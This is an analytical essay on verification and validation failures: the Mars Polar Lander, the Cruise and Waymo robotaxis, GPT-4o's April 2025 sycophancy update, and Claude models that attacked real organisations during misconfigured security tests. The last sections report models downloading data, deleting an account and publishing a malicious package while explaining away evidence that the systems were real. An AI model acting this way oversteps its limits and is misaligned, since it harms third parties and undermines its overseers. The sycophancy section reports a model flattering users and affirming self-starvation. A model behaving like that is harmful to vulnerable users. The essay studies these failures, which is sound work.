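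Together these ensure that the engines stop at touchdown. They don't ensure that the engines keep running until then. Suppose that a sensor signals once when its leg unfolds and again when its foot lands. The legs meet S1, which requires a signal at landing and does not forbid one earlier. The software meets S2 by stopping the engines at 40 metres. S is false, and one such case is enough to show that

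S1, S2 ⊬ S

where ⊬ is the negation of ⊢. Either of two further assumptions would have closed the gap:

- **A, about the legs:** a good sensor gives two consecutive touchdown readings only when its foot is on the ground.
- **B, about the software:** readings from above 40 metres have no effect on the engines. (B also needs a fact about the legs, that they cause no false signals after they have settled.)

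The programmers relied on A. The leg designers left the false signal in place, so they relied on B, whether or not they thought about it. Both assumptions were false, and each concerned the other team's part. The leg designers could have filtered the signal if they had taken on A as a requirement, and the programmers could have added their one line of code if they had taken on B. The lander needed only one of these fixes, but each team could have kept verifying its own part indefinitely without discovering that the lander had neither.

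An engineer verifies a part by assuming that its surroundings, including other parts, behave in a certain way. Someone must then show that the other parts' guaranteed behavior satisfies those assumptions, or an interface gap remains. No test of a single part can show this, and the work can grow quickly. Ten parts have ten specifications but 45 possible pairs, though not every pair interacts. The parts can also be companies, or AI agents that pass work to one another.

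On most projects this work falls to systems engineers, and both Mars projects were short of them. NASA found that the orbiter had no mission systems engineer during its flight. Including the rockets, the lander and orbiter together cost about as much to develop as the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission alone. Many of the lander's key technical areas depended on one person each, and much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods. JPL concluded that these conditions had led to a breakdown in communication between groups. Lutz had traced most faulty interactions on Voyager and Galileo to the same problem.

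### Breached and missing interface specifications

The argument about the orbiter's units is of a different kind. Let S1 be the requirement that the file gives impulses in newton-seconds, and S2 the requirement that the navigation software reads them as newton-seconds. If both are met, the navigators work with the right impulses. This argument was valid, but it failed in practice because the program that wrote the file did not meet S1. An interface specification is *breached* when the teams have agreed on something and one part departs from it. It is *missing* when one part depends on a property of another part that no specification requires.

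A tester can find a breach of a specification by comparing one part with the document, without understanding the other part. The repair is also obvious, since the document shows which side is wrong. When a specification is missing, every part can pass its tests, so someone has to notice the unstated assumption, by comparing what the teams believe about each other's work or by running the parts together in realistic conditions. The teams must then decide which of them should make the assumption true. With the lander, either team could reasonably have expected the other to do it.

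Neither loss was purely a failure of parts to fit together. The navigators were never told that the orbiter would skip its daily flip, and checking the units would not have revealed this. With the right units, though, the file would have recorded the extra firings correctly, and the surprise would probably have done little harm. On the lander project, the system-level requirements included the protective clause, but engineers left it out of both the programmers' specification and the list of requirements to be verified in system testing. Comparing either document with the system-level requirements would have revealed the omission. This comparison checks one description against another, so it counts as verification in Pezzè and Young's sense. It would not have revealed that the sensors gave false signals, which none of the three documents mentioned.

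The distinction mattered in the weeks between the two losses. On 10 November 1999 NASA advised the lander project to check its units throughout and to audit all data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin for compliance with the interface specifications. This was the right remedy for a breach of those specifications. But the audit did not cover the touchdown signal, which passed from a sensor to a computer inside the lander, and a compliance audit cannot find a requirement that nobody wrote down.

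NASA also recommended a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. JPL assembled more than 50 senior specialists to produce one, and they issued their final report two days before the landing. Their list of possible failures included an early touchdown signal. They were satisfied with Lockheed Martin's description of the software's design and testing, but the description turned out to be wrong about what the program did.

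## Cruise 2023: a safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then pulled forward to get out of the traffic and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. The taxi's cameras, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, recorded the accident.

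The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned and published two investigations (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash. Neither examined Cruise's safety engineering as a whole. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University combined the timelines from both investigations and drew lessons for safety engineers in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

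### Seventeen seconds on 5th Street

The taxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | Event | Taxi's speed |
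|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands it to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
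| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The software had tracked the woman for half a minute. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

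Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her if it had begun to brake when she landed in its lane, 21.5 feet (6.5 metres) before the point of impact. The software began to brake half a second later. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's figures, because the taxi was still about 23 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her, more than three times the distance it needed.

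### Why the taxi moved again

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's response to a collision depended on what the taxi had hit, where on the taxi the impact occurred and how severe it was. In some cases the software kept the taxi still, and in many others it made the taxi pull over. Here it should have made an emergency stop, but it made an "outermost lane stop" because it had classified the collision as a less severe side impact.

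The collision detector used the software's record of nearby objects' positions to work out which side of the taxi had been hit. The woman was so close to the front of the taxi that its lidar detected little of her except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the taxi, even though another part of the software had just braked because something was in front.

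The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so a stop in that lane should not have required it to move. But the software's map mislabeled the lane's edge, and the software did not accept the taxi's position as a stopping place.

The sensors gave other signs of what had happened. The anti-lock brakes reacted when the wheel ran over the woman. A left-side camera showed her lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. As the taxi dragged her, her body resisted its motion and a wheel spun. The taxi stopped only because the software treated the resulting mismatch between the wheels as a vehicle fault. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

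The taxi had also sent a request for help to remote operators in Arizona, but it stood still for only a twentieth of a second. The operators connected within about five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

### Verification, validation or neither

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. At least three other failures remain, and different checks apply to each.

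If the specification required the software to distinguish frontal collisions from side collisions, mistaking one for the other is a matter for verification. The software's answer was wrong even though the detector ran as its programmers had written it. Testers could have placed a dummy low on the ground in front of a taxi and compared the software's answer with where the taxi actually hit it.

The rule about leaving the lane is a matter for validation. Cruise wanted its taxis to reach a "minimal risk condition" away from moving traffic, which was sensible in general. (In the industry, the term means only a stable, stopped state, not one guaranteed to have minimal risk.) Residents and emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis blocking the road, and Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise may have chosen the rule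 in response. If Cruise had asked those people whether a taxi should clear the lane after a minor collision, most would probably have agreed. To get a useful objection, Cruise would have had to ask about a collision with a person whose location the software did not know.

The last failure is that nothing required the software to establish where a struck person was before the taxi moved. Cruise has not published its full specification, but the relevant part of the satisfaction argument must have looked roughly like this:

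- R: the taxi does not drag or run over anyone it has already hit.
- S: after hitting a person with its front, the taxi stays where it is; after a less severe collision to the side, it pulls over.
- W: a person hit by the side of the taxi is clear of it when it pulls over.

Everybody wanted the requirement R. The weak point is the assumption W, which neither validation nor verification covers. W is doubtful even if the software always identifies the side of impact correctly, since a cyclist hit from the side can fall under a car. Better perception would have prevented this dragging, but W would still be doubtful. Neither check covers the wrong lane edge on the map either, since that was false information about the street within the software itself.

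Koopman proposes the missing requirement that a vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under it, is unambiguous. Engineers could have written this requirement without foreseeing the Nissan's role in the crash, which Cruise employees had called an "insane hypothetical", just as they could have required a spacecraft to survive a loss of vision without predicting a cloud of debris. A rule to stay still in every case would not be enough either. In Foretellix's account, a stationary delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user.

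### The requirement in the recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise said the defect could make a taxi pull over when it should have stayed still, after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. It reported that the updated software would have kept the taxi still on 2 October. The recall in effect added or strengthened a requirement that a taxi stay still after a collision of this kind.

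This is narrower than Koopman's requirement. In its description, Cruise did not say whether the new software tried to detect the person or only classified such collisions better. The recall also did not address the taxi's behaviour before the collision. The taxi had more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

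The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, had opened its investigation into whether Cruise's vehicles took enough care around pedestrians. *ODI Resume* (2025), the notice that closed the case, records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three caused injuries. NHTSA closed the case partly because Cruise had gone out of business.

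### ISO 21448: hazards without a malfunction

Carmakers' standard for hazards of this kind is ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electronics that malfunction. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the definition of SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from "functional insufficiencies" of the intended function or its implementation. An insufficiency may do no harm until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, exposes it. In the Cruise crash, the insufficiencies included the poor tracking and the missing requirement, and the triggering condition was a person lying where the lidar could hardly detect her.

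The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the scenarios make the vehicle behave hazardously. The examples here are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in plain view | Area 2: a parked van hides a child, and the developers know that the software brakes late |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a carnival float that nobody thought of, which the software handles well | Area 3: a person under the bumper, whom the software places at the side |

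Engineers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains how. For area 2, they modify the function until the known scenarios are unlikely enough to cause hazardous behaviour. For area 3, they search for scenarios they have not thought of, for instance by varying test conditions systematically or at random. A scenario they discover moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful modification then moves it to area 1. They must also show statistically that the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is acceptably low. The size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does.

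According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard relies mainly on verification for known scenarios and recommends exploration on real roads and long-term fleet tests for unknown ones. The developer must keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

### Could the standard have found the Cruise scenario?

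Road testing over the distance Cruise's fleet had driven, a little over 5 million miles, would probably not have found the defect. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the defect once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such collisions occur independently at a constant rate, averaging one every m miles, the chance of driving d miles without one is e^(−d/m). For 5 million miles, this chance is 61% at the high end of Cruise's estimated rate and 95% at the low end.

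Ruling it out takes far longer. To be 95% confident that such collisions happen less than once in 10 million miles, a developer needs e^(−d/m) to be no more than 0.05, which means driving about 30 million miles without one. To show a rate below once in 100 million miles, it must drive about 300 million. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the driving needed for such demonstrations and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road tests.

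An earlier step in the standard looks more promising. Before searching for triggers, engineers list the ways the vehicle could behave dangerously and ask whether anyone could be hurt. The standard's example is a car that brakes when it should not, which could cause a rear-end collision. Engineers can list that without knowing what would make the car brake. They could also have listed "the taxi moves off with a person underneath" and then asked what might cause it, and an obvious answer is a failure to locate the person.

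*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that a scenario can be unknown because one of its factors is new or because nobody has considered a particular combination of familiar ones. The Cruise crash looks like the second kind, since pedestrians being hit, people falling in the road, sensor blind spots close to the vehicle and taxis pulling over are all familiar. Simulation was useful once someone knew what to simulate. After the crash, Cruise worked out when the defect could recur with about three weeks of simulation and searching through driving data.

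A team can't tell from ISO 21448 when to stop looking for hazardous scenarios. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. A team could follow every step carefully and still miss the one in the Cruise crash. The standard does at least assign someone the task of looking for false assumptions and missing requirements.

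### Waymo and the school buses

The law already set the requirement for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped while children get on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's vehicles repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

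Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two parts of the software. The first, a feature that kept the vehicles from holding up priority traffic, including public and school buses, had been there for some time without causing this problem. A release dated 20 August then changed the second, which predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it was in the bus's way. As with Cruise, a sensible rule about not obstructing traffic made a vehicle move when it should have stayed still.

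Waymo's software, by contrast, broke a rule that already existed. A tester could have written a check from the statute that puts a vehicle in front of a bus with its lights flashing and fails the vehicle if it moves before the lights go off. This is verification, and the failure resembles the wrong units in the Mars Climate Orbiter's file. The written rule also made violations easy to recognise. Cameras on the buses recorded them, and Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo reported no collisions, but according to Michigan Public (2025), the school district in Austin described one case in which a vehicle drove past while a student was still in the road.

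Waymo installed a correction on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service at school times because it believed the fixes were sufficient. The district had counted 19 incidents at about that time, five of them after Waymo wrote to reassure it on 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. By 23 January the count was 23, and Education Week (2026) quotes the district as saying that violations had continued after the recall.

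One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. On 12 January an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo vehicle.

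The software waited for a person's judgement before moving, which is roughly what Koopman had wanted Cruise's taxi to do. But the satisfaction argument then depends on the assistant answering correctly, which did not happen on 12 January.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

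A majority of incidents after the update does not by itself show that the update failed. Vehicles had widely run the faulty release for only about two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year followed, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the monthly rate had dropped sharply. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, and its investigators still have to determine how many of the later ones came from the old software error and how many had another cause, such as a wrong answer by a remote assistant.

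## GPT-4o in April 2025: changes that looked good singly and failed together

In April 2025, four months before Waymo's release broke an existing law, OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, that broke a rule the company had written itself. The update made GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs. ChatGPT supplied the affirmations.

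OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

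### Reward signals and what changed in them

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large body of data, trains it further on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training process scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The score is a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether the response is correct, safe, consistent with the company's behaviour rules and liked by users. The weights matter as much as the signals, because a response that loses points on one signal can regain them on another.

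The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

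Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal and a second change each add 2 points to the flattering answer's score. The candid answer still wins by 1 point with either change alone, but with both the flattering answer wins by 1, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. Testers who tried each change separately and recorded only which answer won would have approved both, missing that the margin had shrunk from 3 points to 1 each time.

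OpenAI has not published the real weights or a comparison of models trained with and without each change, so its explanation is a plausible hypothesis, parts of which later research supports. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model.

Users' votes can reward flattery, though less consistently than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices between responses. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, and the rest were ties. This gap of 8.6 percentage points widened to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, where agreement is most likely to do harm. In a dataset built to study people's values in five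 countries, the preferred response was slightly more often the less agreeable one.

Memory may also have contributed. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Other work suggests that the thumbs signal may not have taught GPT-4o to flatter. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026). Before any training on human preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. GPT-4o is much larger and was trained differently, so these percentages may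 not apply to it. But if earlier training had already left it with a tendency to flatter, weakening whatever restrained that tendency would be enough to bring it out.

### The checks before release

OpenAI tests changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model. The April update went through all of its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
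|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tests for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Small-scale user tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
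| Launch test for sycophancy | Did not exist | None |

Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testing did not explicitly cover it. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The figures were good, but a few people were uneasy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

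The user tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether it helps people or flatters them. Both the training and the test relied on the same domain assumption, that people approve of responses that serve them well. Testing with more users would have made the measurement more precise, but it would not have made that assumption more accurate.

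### A bad proxy, a missing test or a bad combination

This was arguably a failure of goals, which alignment researchers would call a failure of outer alignment. The thumbs signal was a stand-in for whether ChatGPT had helped somebody, much as the allergy field stood in for the allergy. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. What people like in the moment can also differ from what they would choose on reflection. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users preferred a model's original responses when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose a retrained version's responses more often than they had for immediate preference, though not significantly more than half the time. Cheng (2026) reports that sycophantic AI made people who had discussed a real conflict with it more convinced that they were right and more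 eager to keep using it.

However, the evidence about what users like is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had participants talk through decisions with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and enjoyable. More importantly, OpenAI stated what it wanted in its Model Spec, a public document of behaviour rules, not in the reward, and the Model Spec was right about flattery.

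The simplest reading is that OpenAI failed to test a known requirement. On 11 April, two weeks before the update, OpenAI (2025) published a version of its Model Spec with a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which requires that the facts in an answer to an objective question stay the same however the user phrases it. A tester could check this by asking each question twice, with the user leaning opposite ways, and comparing the answers. Reducing sycophancy had been a public aim since at least February, when The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* covered an expanded edition of the spec. Researchers had also published suitable tests by 2023. In one that Yang and colleagues used, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions, and the score is how often the model picks the user's side.

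Under the rule, the model should also give constructive criticism of people's work, which is harder to test. The Model Spec illustrates this with a haiku that breaks the traditional syllable pattern. OpenAI marks one friendly reply as a violation because it does not mention the pattern. The acceptable reply is also friendly, but it points out the broken pattern and suggests improvements. Most work that people show to a chatbot can't be checked against such a clear pattern, so testers might have disagreed about how much criticism a reply needed, though they would hardly have disagreed about praise for starving oneself.

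The remaining explanation is that the changes caused the failure in combination. That would explain why separate tests of each change might have given no warning, but not why OpenAI released the model, because it also evaluated the combined model. The Mars Polar Lander engineers never repeated the test of the legs and software together after fixing the wiring, whereas OpenAI tested the finished model but did not measure sycophancy, the property that mattered.

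There was also a different kind of gap, between the checks themselves. Safety evaluators tested mainly for misuse by malicious users, while the user tests measured satisfaction, so neither covered a model that harms well-meaning people by pleasing them. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the release process. This resembles an interface gap, although a single sycophancy test would have closed it.

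Boehm's two questions therefore explain most of why the update reached the public. The requirement was right, but the model did not meet it, and a test that could block a release would probably have stopped this one, whether the cause was the thumbs signal, memory or several changes at once. The questions explain less about how the model came to flatter people, since that may have depended on how the changes combined. They also don't explain why the user tests were falsely reassuring, which was due to a mistaken belief about what approval means. No one can put percentages on these shares from OpenAI's account, but of the failures examined so far, only the wrong units in the Mars Climate Orbiter's file and Waymo's school bus failures are as clearly verification failures.

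### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of qualitative signals even when user tests look good. This rule would have reversed the April decision if the company had given enough weight to the testers' unease. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The software developer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first account thin, but on the day the second appeared he compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

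Some of the remedies in OpenAI's first account call for more caution. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy than a thumbs-up but still an imperfect one. It also promised more personalization. Letting users choose a blunter default personality could reduce flattery, but the results on user profiles suggest that a model may agree with users more when it knows more about them. In MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, the researcher Jain argues that developers can personalize models without making them more agreeable, but that separating the two needs more work.

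### Has sycophancy fallen since?

GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, was much less sycophantic in OpenAI's tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64%. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. In all these tests, OpenAI compared its own models using its own measure.

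A broader comparison found more mixed results. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 published experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared in newer models, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. But the tendency to give more praise to whatever the user prefers had grown stronger.

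Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages, one for each side of 30 decisions, to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They counted the arguments each model gave for and against the side the user leaned towards. Every model gave more arguments for that side than against it, with no significant trend after 2024. This is compatible with Queen and Zou's results, because a model can stand firm on a fact and still give one-sided advice where no answer is plainly correct.

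One-sided advice may also do less harm than expected. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 people, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the experts they surveyed had predicted the reverse. This effect almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot. The decisions were mostly standard economics problems, such as how to invest money, so the result gives little reason to think one-sided advice is safe for someone with an eating disorder.

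Sycophancy still varies widely between models and subjects. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models. Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and GPT 5.4 scored relatively low, while the most sycophantic models included Doubao Seed 1.8, GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied people seeking personal guidance and found sycophancy in 38% of the conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted by Willison).

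Most of these comparisons test models through programming interfaces (APIs), while most of the people at risk use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that the two can give different results. Results from the same interface may also change over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested one API twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed.

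## Claude in misconfigured security tests, 2026: a model told that real systems were simulated

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its security tests had done harm. In exercises meant to measure how well Claude could attack computer systems, Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the exercises, knew this.

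The exercises were "capture-the-flag" challenges, a common security test. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find a piece of secret information, the flag. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that block hacking in its released products, to find out what the models themselves could do. Such a test is safe only if the model cannot reach anything outside the test environment.

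### From six runs to seven

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out a week later. Staff had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents across six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

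The search missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, a single run from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, describes all four. By then, staff had scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged in a first pass. They found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

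Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained access, whether or not it did, so this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them.

### What the models took the real systems to be

Each of the four incidents involved a different model, and the models did not all make the same mistake.

| Model | What it took the real systems to be | How the run ended |
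|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | The model used up its allowance of text |

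In the exercise for Opus 4.7, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. After failing for a long time to find the flag where it was supposed to be, the model came across the real company and mistook it for the target. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

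Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to reach a security company's database. The model had noted early on in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

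The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for the target, it reached the internet. It tested at length whether what it had found was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. Acting on that belief, it broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it later recognised that the company was real.

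The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration, this one in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it attacked a third party's machine. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but it treated whatever it found as part of the exercise.

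### How the diagnosis changed

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) It had some good reasons. The models had been given false information and told to attack something, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a real-looking target was not clear evidence of a real one. The most recent of the three models had also stopped when it realised where it was. Even so, Anthropic thought the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whether or not it believed the systems were real.

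By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment calls the two alignment problems **biased reasoning**, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and **recklessness**, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

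Anthropic stood by the operational part of its diagnosis, that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* accordingly presented the September findings as a case of a model believing false information about its surroundings. That account fits the open connection, but not the rest of what Anthropic had found. Whoever set up the test is at fault if a model holds a false belief because it was misinformed, but the model shares the fault if it keeps that belief by explaining away the evidence.

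### Fresh copies and the same evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs that its actions had produced, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of cases, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and not addressed the question in the other 27%. For the period when the internal research model was testing the internet, fresh copies judged 66% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system, while the original had clearly labelled 31% as real.

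Part of this gap could be reasonable, because nobody had told the fresh copies that they were in a simulation. In an invented example, each output is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one output, a copy that began with no opinion either way would put the chance of a real system at 80%, while a model that began 99% sure of a simulation would put it at only 4%. After five independent outputs, though, the model that began sure of a simulation should be 91% sure that the system is real. In practice, outputs are not independent, since a good simulation would reproduce many of the same signs together, but Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and its reasoning still leaned towards a simulation at the end.

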